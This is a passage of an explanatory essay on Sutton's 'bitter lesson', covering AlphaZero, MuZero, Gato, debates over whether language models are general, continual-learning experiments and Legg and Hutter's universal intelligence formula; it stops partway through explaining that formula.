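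Weather forecasting and oil exploration support Sutton's view that compute matters but count against his claim that built-in knowledge leads to a plateau. Conventional forecasting programs solve physical equations for the atmosphere, and oil companies' programs solve equations for waves travelling through rock. Both contain a great deal of human knowledge, and both kept improving as compute grew. Built-in knowledge can scale very well when it is accurate and takes the form of equations that a computer can solve in ever finer detail.

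### Twenty years of vision papers

Yousefi and Collins asked whether researchers had followed the lesson. They sampled 200 papers a year from the 2005 to 2024 proceedings of CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision. Three language models scored each title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five questions, including how far the work favoured learning over engineering, search over rules of thumb, and methods that scale with compute. Average scores for learning and scalability rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020. The score for search did not rise similarly.

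They then compared the scores with citations. Together, the five scores explained about 3% of the variation in the logarithm of citation counts among papers from 2005, 31% among those from 2017 and 18% among those from 2024. Scalability and learning had the clearest positive relationships with citations. Generality was never a statistically significant predictor at the 5% level after controlling for the other four scores, though the scores overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate.

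This evidence covers what vision researchers did and what their colleagues cited. It can't show that the scalable methods worked better, since papers on a fashionable technique attract citations anyway. No human experts checked the scores, and the language models may have recognised famous papers. The scoring instructions also counted gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, as a form of search. On that definition, the search score should have risen with deep learning, but it didn't, which casts some doubt on what the models were measuring.

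### Separating algorithms from scale in language models

Gundlach and colleagues come closest to testing Sutton's later formulation. They started from an earlier estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. They asked which inventions were responsible.

The researchers began with small networks and changed one component at a time, measuring how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed standard. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. Adding improvements from other studies still left the total below a factor of 100, so most of the supposed gain did not appear at this scale.

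Much of the improvement seems to come from one design change, the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM, the older kind of network, reads text in order and carries a memory forward. A transformer, introduced in 2017, can relate all the words in a passage to each other directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest standard of performance and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. When they extended the trend to the compute levels of 2023, the switch to transformers and a better way of dividing compute between network size and training text together accounted for 88% of the improvement they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

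The extrapolation is long, because the largest network in these experiments had about 29 million weights, far fewer than any leading language model of 2023. The reconstructed gain was also 3,360-fold rather than 22,000-fold, and Gundlach and colleagues report another researcher's argument that the original estimate may be about ten times too high. Still, the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs appeared within the range they tested. This fits Sutton's restatement well, because the most valuable algorithm was one whose benefits increased with compute. It also partly supports Brooks's view, because people had to invent the transformer, and more compute would not have given the LSTM the same advantage.

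### Whether Sutton chose his examples after the fact

Sutton picked four fields in which search and learning had already beaten other methods. He did not explain how he chose them or look for counterexamples. Nielsen offers several. Nobody builds operating systems or pocket calculators with deep learning. He also says that better algorithms that came from human understanding have contributed far more than faster hardware to factorising large whole numbers.

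One could reply that these aren't AI problems. Nielsen thinks this would make the lesson true by definition, since people tend to call a problem "AI" only when explicit programming handles it badly. His point is a fair objection to the idea that compute beats understanding throughout computer science. But Sutton's essay is about AI research, and chess, Go, speech and vision were central problems in that field long before anyone knew which methods would succeed.

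The vagueness of "ultimately" is a more serious difficulty. Nielsen asks whether it means five years, twenty or a hundred. If a knowledge-based program still leads after twenty years, a defender of the lesson can always say that the general method needs more time. To test the lesson, someone would have to choose the problems and the competing methods in advance, and say how much compute the general method should need to win. Nielsen also quotes Danilo Rezende, a researcher at DeepMind, who suggested a narrower version in which the lesson applies more in fields where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This version would explain why the lesson fits speech and vision better than weather forecasting, and evidence could disprove it.

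## AlphaZero, MuZero and Gato: a general method is not a general system

Sutton's essay cites Go as a case where general methods beat those built on human knowledge of the domain. Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind built a series of game-playing programs that each needed less of that knowledge than the one before. The final one, MuZero, applied the same learning method to 60 games, but each network it trained could play only one of them.

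### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a board position and gives two outputs. One is a probability for every possible move, which the search uses to decide where to look first. The other is a *value* between −1 and 1, which estimates how the game will end for the player to move (−1 is a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win). Training starts with random weights, so at first both outputs are useless.

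Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how the program improves them:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it uses Monte Carlo tree search to sample possible continuations. The search favours moves that have a high probability, that have led to high values so far, and that it has seldom tried.
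2. When a continuation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value. The search averages this estimate into the values of the moves that led there, then starts another continuation.
3. After several hundred continuations, the program counts how often the search tried each move. These counts give an improved set of move probabilities, from which the program chooses its actual move.
4. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result.
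5. Training adjusts the weights so that, for each position in the game, the network's value moves closer to the final result and its move probabilities move closer to those of the search.
6. The program plays its next games with the adjusted network.

For each position, training tries to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's prediction of that result. For each move a, π(a) is the probability from the search and p(a) is the probability from the network. The first term is the squared error in the prediction, and the second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The full formula also includes a small penalty for large weights.

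Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B a probability of 0.3, and estimates the position's value at 0.2. The search then tries A 200 times and B 560 times out of 800, which gives probabilities of 0.25 and 0.7. If the player loses, the squared error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. Training lowers the value estimate towards −1 and shifts probability from A to B.

This works because looking ahead corrects many of the network's mistakes. A capture may look good until the search finds that the opponent can reply by taking the queen. After enough similar cases, the network gives such captures a low probability before the search begins, so the search can focus on better moves. People don't have to label good moves because the search identifies them.

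### What human knowledge each program removed

The original AlphaGo learned partly from human games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes its "policy networks", which selected moves, and its "value networks", which evaluated positions. Silver and colleagues first trained a policy network to predict human experts' moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server, then improved it through self-play. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol and later won a 2017 match against another champion, Ke Jie (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*).

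AlphaGo Zero did not train on human games. It started from the rules and random moves, and after three days of training it beat the original AlphaGo 100–0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). But it still used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board makes no difference to the game, which gave it eight training positions for every one it played.

Chess doesn't have Go's symmetries, since pawns only move forward. AlphaZero therefore did not use them, and DeepMind used the same network design and almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. The final results appeared in December 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues.

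AlphaZero still needed the rules during its search to work out which moves were legal, what position each would lead to and when the game was over. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced those rules with predictions. MuZero's network converts the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible move, it predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. It also estimates move probabilities and a value for each state. The hidden states don't have to correspond to real board positions, as long as they lead to accurate predictions of rewards, values and good moves.

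| Program | Knowledge of the game at the start | Games | Main results | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | expert games, rules, symmetries | Go | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 30 million expert positions, then self-play |
| AlphaGo Zero | rules, symmetries | Go | beat AlphaGo 100–0 | 3 days |
| AlphaZero | rules | chess, shogi, Go | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against the chess program Stockfish; won 91.2% of games against the shogi program Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero | 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi, 13 days for Go |
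| MuZero | legal moves in the current position | chess, shogi, Go and 57 Atari video games | matched AlphaZero at the board games; beat the previous best Atari program in 42 of 57 games | 12 hours for an Atari game |

The short training times understate how much computation AlphaZero needed. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate its games, so nine hours of chess training would have taken a single chip about five years. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for the same number of steps, not against another version that DeepMind had trained for more than four times as long.

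MuZero's median Atari score was about 2,041 on a scale where random play scores 0 and human testers score 100, but it did worse than the testers in six games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, it scored 0 points, while the human testers scored 4,753.

People also still adapted the method to each kind of game. Schrittwieser and colleagues designed a different way to represent moves for each of chess, shogi, Go and Atari, and used 800 simulated continuations per move in board games but 50 in Atari. Even so, MuZero needed much less preparation than the General Problem Solver because it learned the effects of actions from experience, whereas the General Problem Solver's programmers had to write down every action and its effects.

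### One network for each game

DeepMind's announcement of the 2018 results, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), calls AlphaZero "a single system that taught itself from scratch" to master three games. The team's scientific paper reports training "separate instances" for chess, shogi and Go. Both descriptions are accurate if "system" means the learning procedure, but a reader could easily think the announcement describes one program that plays all three games, which DeepMind had not built. DeepMind also trained MuZero afresh for each game.

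These results show that, for each of many games, the method can produce a network that plays it well. The claim that it can produce one network that plays all of them well is much stronger, and it doesn't follow however many games we add to the list. Evidence that a method is general therefore isn't evidence that the networks it produces are general.

In the interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel relayed to Sutton the philosopher Toby Ord's point that MuZero is a general framework for training specialised intelligences, not a general intelligence itself. Ord also wondered whether this was a limitation of reinforcement learning, which might provide too little information to learn more than one thing at a time, or only of the way DeepMind had set MuZero up.

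Sutton replied that the idea was "totally general" and that DeepMind's researchers had not been trying to build one agent for all the games. He thinks of an agent as like a person, who lives in one world where chess and Atari are different situations. On this view, an agent does not need a new network for each game.

Sutton is right that the MuZero experiments can't show that a shared network was impossible, because nobody tried to train one. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) cites several earlier programs that used reinforcement learning to learn many Atari games, or many tasks in a 3D environment, with a single network. But Sutton's answer defends the generality of the idea, and Ord's description of what DeepMind built is still accurate.

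How much the distinction matters depends on the purpose. A company that wants a program for one known game, and has a simulator that can play it millions of times, can train a new network. But someone who wants a machine to cope with unfamiliar situations can't rely on training it separately for each one. DeepMind acknowledged in its announcement that highly skilled systems often failed at even slightly modified tasks.

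### Gato: one set of weights for 604 tasks

Reed and colleagues, also at DeepMind, distinguished between using one network design for many tasks and using one network with the same weights for all of them. They placed the best board-game programs, including MuZero, in the first category and built Gato for the second. Gato could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

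Gato is a transformer with about 1.2 billion weights. Its developers turned every kind of data into a sequence of numbered units called *tokens*. They split text into word fragments, cut images into small squares, gave each button press a number, and rounded continuous quantities, such as the force on a robot's joint, to one of 1,024 levels. The network learned to predict the next token, as a language model does, but only when that token was text or an action. During use, software converts the predicted action tokens into button presses or movements. Because different tasks can look alike, the developers usually began by showing Gato part of a successful demonstration of the intended task.

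AlphaZero learned games by trial and error, whereas Gato imitated recordings, mostly of specialised reinforcement learning agents that had already learned each task. DeepMind thus used general methods to produce many narrow systems, then trained a general one on their behaviour.

The total of 604 tasks makes Gato sound broader than it was. It appears to consist of 596 control tasks and eight collections of text and images. One set of 3D environments supplied 254 of the control tasks, and another 79 were Atari games. Gato scored at least 50 on more than 450 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the performance of the specialised agent it imitated. This is a fairly low threshold, and it compares Gato with other programs, not people.

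Training on many kinds of task made Gato worse at Atari games. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 games. A network of the same design and size, trained only on 51 Atari games, beat the average human in 44 of them. In the other seven, the agents that network learned from had also scored below the human average.

This resembles Newell's trade-off between generality and power, but Gato may simply have been too small. Reed and colleagues limited its size so that it could control a robot in real time. Performance improved with size across the three versions they tested, and they expected larger versions to do better still.

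### Whether training on many tasks helped with new ones

A box containing 60 MuZero networks and a switch to choose between them would technically be one program that plays 60 games. A single shared network is more interesting only if learning one task helps with another. To test this, Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of the original training, then trained a smaller version of Gato further on a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared it with networks whose earlier training had covered less data, or that had no earlier training at all. The results were mixed:

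- When the task was to swing a pole upright on a moving cart, earlier training on all the data helped most, followed by training on similar control tasks. Images and text alone gave no benefit.
- For an assembly task with a simulated robot arm, the order was the same but the advantage of using all the data was smaller. Training on images and text alone made performance worse.
- For collecting apples in a 3D environment, training on similar tasks was enough to approach the maximum score. Images and text also helped, perhaps because the environment looked fairly natural.
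- For Atari boxing, no earlier training helped. A network that started with random weights seemed to do best.

A test with a real robot gave a more encouraging result. Gato's training data included robots stacking red blocks on blue ones. The researchers then trained it further on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes to record, and it succeeded in 60% of attempts. A network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded in one of 200 attempts. This is substantial transfer, but the two tasks are very similar.

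Sutton told Patel that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere" and that researchers, not the learning algorithms, were responsible when a network generalised well. He also pointed out that training a network on something new often makes it worse at what it had already learned. The robot result suggests that his claim about transfer is too strong. It is weaker evidence against his claim about researchers, because people chose both the original data and the closely related new task.

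Gato was also poor at learning a new task from a demonstration alone. It could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, and a single image could use more than a hundred of them. In early tests on new environments, a demonstration made no significant difference. To add a task, its developers had to retrain it, changing its weights. Gato was therefore general across the tasks in its training data but had little general ability to learn new ones.

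Its successor *RoboCat* (2023) used largely the same training procedure for 253 robot tasks, with data from two kinds of simulated robot setup and three kinds of real one. To add a new real-world task, the developers trained the network on 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations of it. The adapted network could then generate more data for the next round of general training. This made the system easier to extend, but people still had to demonstrate each new task.

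*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still treats performing well across diverse environments and tasks as a central challenge. It proposes that agents learn reusable knowledge about objects, physics and the consequences of actions, then adapt it to each environment. MuZero also learned the consequences of actions, but separately for each game, so nothing it learned in one game could help it in another.

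## Large language models and the dispute over whether they follow the bitter lesson

Gato's developers had to collect demonstrations of the hundreds of tasks they wanted it to perform. Developers of a large language model first train it on a single task, predicting the next token in a text, from which it learns a wide range of abilities.

### How predicting text produces many abilities

The network reads the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The quantity it tries to reduce, averaged over an enormous collection of text, is

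−log p

where p is the probability the network gave to the correct token. Suppose a passage begins "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2. Using natural logarithms, the error is 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the error falls to 0.11. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is simply the next word on the page.

The training task never changes, but different passages require different knowledge. The network needs geography to complete the sentence about France, arithmetic to continue "17 + 25 =", and some French to continue a page that gives each sentence in English and then in French. Developers don't have to define a separate task for each. To write text, the network produces a likely next token, software adds it to the passage, and the network runs again on the longer passage.

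### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

OpenAI's GPT-3, a network with 175 billion weights, showed in 2020 how broadly this method applies. Its developers tested it on dozens of tasks without adjusting its weights for any of them. They put each task into the *prompt*, the text the network continues. A prompt might list "dog: chien" and "house: maison" and end with "book:", which makes "livre" the most likely continuation.

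This is *in-context learning*. The examples change the numbers that pass through the network, and therefore its output, but not its weights. *Few-shot* prompts contain several worked examples, while *zero-shot* prompts only describe the task. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) credits the 2020 work with showing that a model could adapt broadly from a few examples while its weights stayed fixed.

OpenAI's results also showed the limits of learning from examples in the prompt. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored about 64% with no examples and 71% with a few dozen, so most of the knowledge it used was already in its weights. When the prompt included examples of addition, it got every two-digit sum right, but only about 80% of three-digit sums and fewer than 10% of five-digit sums. It had evidently not learned a reliable procedure for carrying digits. Later models are far better at arithmetic,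 but they use the same mechanism to pick up a task from the prompt.

AlphaZero needed a new training run for each game, while GPT-3 could answer trivia in one prompt and translate in the next. GPT-3 was therefore a general system. It was also a general learner to a limited extent, since it could learn some tasks from examples in the prompt, but it did not retain what it learned for later prompts.

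### The case that language models are already general

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models of the time had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They listed five ways in which the models were general: topics, tasks, kinds of data, languages, and "instructability", the ability to take on a new task from a prompt.

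Instructability matters most to the argument. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig define narrow systems as those that perform predetermined tasks that engineers explicitly trained them to do. Adding more tasks doesn't make a system general, because the engineers still have to think of each one. By this standard, Gato is narrow despite its 604 tasks. A language model can attempt anything a user can describe, including tasks its designers never imagined. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run many different programs.

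They limit their claim to information tasks that people can do, that someone can pose and answer in ordinary language, and that have measurable results. They also admit that the models of 2023 invented court cases, made simple arithmetic mistakes, and could pass law exams without being fully qualified lawyers. They regard these as failures of performance, not of generality. Their position is consistent, but it requires only modest competence from a model, roughly what Morris and colleagues called "Emerging AGI".

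In 2026, Agüera y Arcas told Musser why training on one task could have such broad effects. Predicting the next word is special, he said, because it requires both grammar and considerable knowledge of the world. He suggested that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a broader capacity. People can lose their language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess, but he said that in language models, linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separated, and the range of possible requests becomes open-ended.

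A model that accepts an open-ended range of requests won't necessarily succeed at an equally wide range, because users can ask for things it does badly. Access to other software closes part of this gap. For instance, a model that is poor at long multiplication can use a calculator, but somebody must have built the calculator. Goertzel told Musser that OpenAI's Astra model, released in September 2026, did his work faster but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. This is one user's impression, and he is asking for more than Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition requires.

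Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes a comment in *Nature* in which four researchers at its San Diego campus also argue that AGI has arrived.

### Narrowness as a matter of who adapts the system

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion without disputing how much language models can do. He defines a system as narrow in a given context if a person has to adapt its behaviour from outside whenever a change in that context calls for it. By this definition, a system can perform many tasks and still be narrow.

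By this definition, most language models are narrow. People write their prompts, retrain them and choose which documents they can look up. Kriuk agrees that larger models cover far more tasks, but he thinks scale has done much less to help them adapt without human help, and almost nothing to help them change their own structure. For example, a transformer with 70 billion weights remains a transformer even when a simple decision tree would suit the problem better.

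Kriuk proposes a rough measure of how far a system adapts itself:

(1 − h/h_max) × ρ

Here h is the number of settings a person must choose for each task, h_max is the number for a specialised, hand-tuned system, and ρ is the scored system's performance as a fraction of the specialised system's. If the specialised system needs 50 settings, a system that needs 5 and performs 95% as well scores (1 − 5/50) × 0.95 = 0.855.

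The result depends heavily on what counts as a setting. A long prompt could count as one setting or hundreds. Kriuk calls the measure crude and admits that developers could improve a system's score by moving human choices into its training. His book is a theoretical proposal and contains no new experiments.

Kriuk describes a program that solves one class of equations and chooses its own settings for each equation. Under his definition, this program could be less narrow than a chatbot because it adapts itself, even though it can only solve equations. Kriuk accepts this awkward consequence because he treats capability and narrowness as independent. His definition measures a system's autonomy, but most people who call a system narrow are talking about its range.

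### The two definitions applied to one request

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's example of "equiantonyms", pairs of words with opposite meanings and the same number of letters, makes a good test. Suppose a user types this definition into a language model, asks for examples, and gets "love" and "hate", then "open" and "shut".

For Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, this is evidence of generality as long as nobody trained the model to find equiantonyms. (Their essay is now on the internet, so later models may have seen the word in training.) The answer is less certain under Kriuk's definition. If typing the request counts as adapting the model from outside, the model is narrow, but so is any employee whose manager has to explain a new task. Elsewhere, Kriuk gives models credit for adapting to a prompt to the extent that the model does the adapting rather than a specialist in writing prompts. That credit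 seems right here, since the model worked out how to find what the user asked for.

Suppose a puzzle website uses the model every day and readers complain that the pairs are too easy. If an editor has to read the complaints and rewrite the prompt, the editor has done the adapting. Kriuk's definition accounts for this dependence on people, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's does not.

The website could instead pass the complaints to the model, which would write a note about choosing rarer words and consult it the next day. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studies similar agents. A coding agent can use feedback on its repairs to revise written instructions, save them, and retrieve them for similar bugs, while the weights of the underlying model do not change. Whether the system has adapted itself depends on whether "system" means the network alone or also includes its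 harness, the software that stores the notes and passes them back. Sutton's dispute with his critics depends partly on the same question.

### Sutton's view: a positive and a negative example

People often cite Sutton's essay as a reason to build larger language models, but Sutton himself is doubtful. In September 2025 he told Patel that language models exploit massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Adding more human text improves the models, and researchers find this satisfying, as they did when they improved systems by writing rules by hand. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models eventually, which would make language models another knowledge-based method that was surpassed.

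In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that language models were both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They made it possible to use far more computation, but the internet is finite and more examples are hard to get. He also called them an unexpected breakthrough in the use of language, which he estimated to be 20% or a quarter of intelligence. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that he called large-scale training on text a "dead end" for superintelligence.

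Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, asks whose knowledge a method uses. Language models need fewer rules from linguists than older programs did, but they need text from a vast number of other people, which is one reason developers have had to scale up data as well as compute.

Rogers doubts that any method could avoid depending on human knowledge in language, because human knowledge is much of what the network has to model. Self-play works for Go because the rules determine who has won, but no program could learn through self-play that the French for "book" is "livre", since that fact depends on how people speak. If Rogers is right, a method that used no human knowledge could not produce a good language model, however much compute it had. Sutton's prediction makes more sense for abilities in which a system can discover its mistakes from what happens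 in the world.

### Goals and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

Sutton's objections go beyond the supply of text. He thinks of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he doesn't regard predicting the next token as a real goal because it has no effect on the world. He told Patel that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and that they don't learn from unexpected events. In his view, training on text gives them no standard for what they ought to say.

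In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel replied that imitation is just reinforcement learning with very short episodes. The model guesses one token and is rewarded according to how well it predicted the real one. This reply is weak because the next token in the training text is the same whatever the model guesses, so the model never has to deal with the consequences of its actions, which is what Sutton cares about.

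Patel's better reply is that developers no longer train models only by imitation. They also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers and code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In the interview, Patel pointed out that a model had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he said mathematics is more like planning with known rules, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world works.

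Patel also argues that human text makes this kind of reinforcement learning possible. If a model trained on text solves a problem in 5% of attempts, a hundred attempts will give about five successes for training to reinforce. A network with random weights would almost never succeed. If exactly one 20-token answer is correct and there are 50,000 possible tokens, a random guess has about one chance in 10⁹⁴ of being right.

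Sutton answered in the interview that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and then added scalable methods. In practice, he said, this has "always turned out to be bad" because people become committed to the human knowledge. AlphaGo is a problem for such a sweeping claim because it started from human games and still beat Lee Sedol. AlphaZero later did better without human games, so Sutton may still be right about the long run. Patel draws the same lesson from the two programs and compares human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were needed to reach later sources of energy.

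Patel accepts much of Sutton's criticism. He agrees that people still build the problems and the programs that check the answers. A model may write tens of thousands of tokens in one attempt and learn only about one bit of information from it, namely whether it succeeded. Animals seem to learn much more from everything they observe along the way. Patel thinks that if language models reach AGI first, the systems they build next will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision. The two disagree mainly about whether language models are a useful step toward such systems.

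Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish objections to how a system works from predictions that it will fail. They would use well-constructed tests to settle both. Sutton makes both kinds of argument. When he says that a system without a goal isn't intelligent, he is defining intelligence, so no test score could change his mind. His claim that learning from experience will eventually produce better systems is a prediction that future results could support or refute.

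### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed base their case for lifelong learning on the *big world hypothesis*, the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. One reason is that the world contains other agents. Two equally complex systems can't each contain a complete model of the other, so every agent has to rely on approximations and should keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is currently in.

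For example, suppose an agent can store only one number and must predict the temperature each day. The temperature is 5 degrees every day for half the year and 25 degrees for the other half. If the agent stops learning, its best fixed prediction is off by an average of 10 degrees. If it keeps learning and always predicts yesterday's temperature, it is off by 20 degrees only on the two days a year when the temperature changes, an average of about 0.1 degrees a day. A larger agent could store both temperatures and the dates on which they change, and would have nothing left to learn. The need for lifelong learning therefore comes from the agent being small relative to its world.

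*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) turns this idea into requirements for experiments. In a suitable simulation, making an agent larger should never bring diminishing returns, and the best possible agent of any finite size should never stop learning. Most artificial tasks are too simple to have either property. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* objects that researchers often impose the agent's limits arbitrarily. It proposes placing the agent inside the environment it is trying to understand, which limits the agent however large it becomes.

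Sutton applies the hypothesis to ordinary work. He told Patel that a new employee becomes useful by learning about particular colleagues and clients, and what they like "as opposed to what average people like". No training set could include all of this in advance. He is probably right that a useful assistant has to keep adapting, but we can't tell from the hypothesis where the assistant should store what it learns. In principle, it could store a client's preferences in its weights or in a file.

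### Why Sutton and Javed reject synthetic data

Many developers hope to get around the shortage of human text with *synthetic data*, which programs generate. Sutton called this "a big mistake" in the Sequoia Capital interview. A simulator is a small program that produces a small world, which will differ from the real one in ways that matter. For example, it can't reproduce all the friction and wear in a particular robot's motors, or what another person is thinking.

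Javed objects to the human labour involved, and gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. Specialists would have to work out what useful training data looked like before they could generate any, whereas a drone that learned from experience could collect its own. He wants agents to build their own simulators and correct them when the world behaves differently.

Rogers similarly says that a model can generate thousands of extra summaries to teach another model what a summary looks like, but it can't invent the facts that belong in them.

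These arguments are strong where a simulator can only approximate the world, but they don't apply to all synthetic data. AlphaZero's games against itself were good training data because the simulator followed the rules exactly. Software can also check formal proofs exactly. Sutton acknowledges that in games and mathematics the rules are already known. The hard cases are those where an agent has to discover how its world works.

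### Whether learning has to change the weights

Sutton's most frequent complaint about language models is that they stop learning when people start using them. When his interviewers at Sequoia Capital suggested that chatbots remember things about their users, he replied, "Their weights never change." The kind of *continual learning* that interests Sutton changes a model's weights while it is in use.

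Javed accepted two partial exceptions, both from the coding company Cursor. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users of its Tab autocomplete model and then updates the weights for everyone. Javed would prefer each person to be able to teach a separate copy. He was also less concerned about training on human text than Sutton had been in 2025, saying that developers could do as much of it as they liked as long as the model kept learning afterwards.

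The main technical obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training can damage old abilities because the same weights contribute to many of them. Cursor reduces this problem by learning from large batches, but one user doesn't generate enough data for that. Sutton says the problem is "totally curable". He would have each weight learn how much it should change, so that most would hardly move in response to a new example. He would also use an algorithm called continual backprop, which occasionally adds units with random weights so that the network keeps its ability to learn new things. Sutton and his colleagues have published continual backprop, but he said he hoped to see the two methods combined successfully in the next couple of years. Javed thinks that developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use these methods.

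Sutton's critics question whether the weights have to change. Patel thinks in-context learning already resembles continual learning within a single prompt, and that models might learn to extend it, perhaps by choosing when to train themselves on new material. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that a whole system can learn during use even if the language model inside it doesn't. *Continual Learning Exam* uses a similarly broad definition, which counts lasting changes to the harness as well as to the weights.

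### What experiments in 2026 found

*Learning on the Job* (2026) provides some of the best evidence for Sutton's critics. It tested agents with frozen weights and an external memory, where they stored lessons from successes, failures and later corrections. With the model Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on its first attempt 2.6 times as often as a version that could only consult a fixed set of documents. The memory also helped an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5. Agents solved 22 of 84 tasks they had previously failed, and one model could use lessons that another had stored.

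These results refute any claim that an agent must change its weights to benefit from experience. They also show an advantage of written memory, since an organisation can copy it into a different model. But 62 of the 84 tasks remained unsolved, so the success rate was still low despite a large relative improvement. Stored lessons can also do harm if an agent applies them to the wrong problem. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* therefore measures whether a revised skill affects other kinds of task as well as the one that prompted the revision.

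Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, found that updating an agent's weights led to better transfer to later situations and less forgetting than in-context learning. Their agent met each situation in a stream only once, because a deployed agent usually can't reset the world and try again. The system saved the agent's experiences and trained on them repeatedly in the background. The method is a good match for the kind of learning Sutton wants, although they tested it on only one adversarial task.

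Forgetting may also be less of an obstacle for existing language models than Sutton suggests. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, reports that models forget less when reinforcement learning trains them on their own attempts than when they learn from outside data, which tends to push a model further from its earlier behaviour. This supports Sutton's preference for learning from experience, but it also supports Patel's idea of starting with a language model, because developers already use the methods in the survey on such models.

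*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods for handling changes such as new subjects, facts that had changed since training, and long interactions in which information built up. Compressing the prompt made models more efficient but did little to help them learn new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use worked best for adapting to changed facts, but it was sensitive to errors in the reward. The paper concludes that some changes require updating the model's weights, while external software can handle others.

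This framing is more useful than asking whether language models learn. A note is enough to record that a client prefers short emails, but it may help an agent acquire an unfamiliar skill no more than a written description helps someone learn to ride a bicycle. Sutton's case for changing the weights is strongest for such skills. However, none of these experiments compared a leading language model with a system trained without human text, so his prediction that experience alone will win remains untested.

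## Legg and Hutter's universal measure and the objection that no intelligence is general

Sutton thinks of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter (2007) had already turned a similar idea into a formula in *Universal Intelligence*. Hutter had earlier devised AIXI, an optimal but uncomputable agent. He and Legg wanted a measure that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. After comparing expert definitions, they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

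### How the formula works

Legg and Hutter borrow the framework of reinforcement learning. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

The agent's universal intelligence is

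Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could simulate, as long as the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, a quantity known as *Kolmogorov complexity*. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves.
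- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it.

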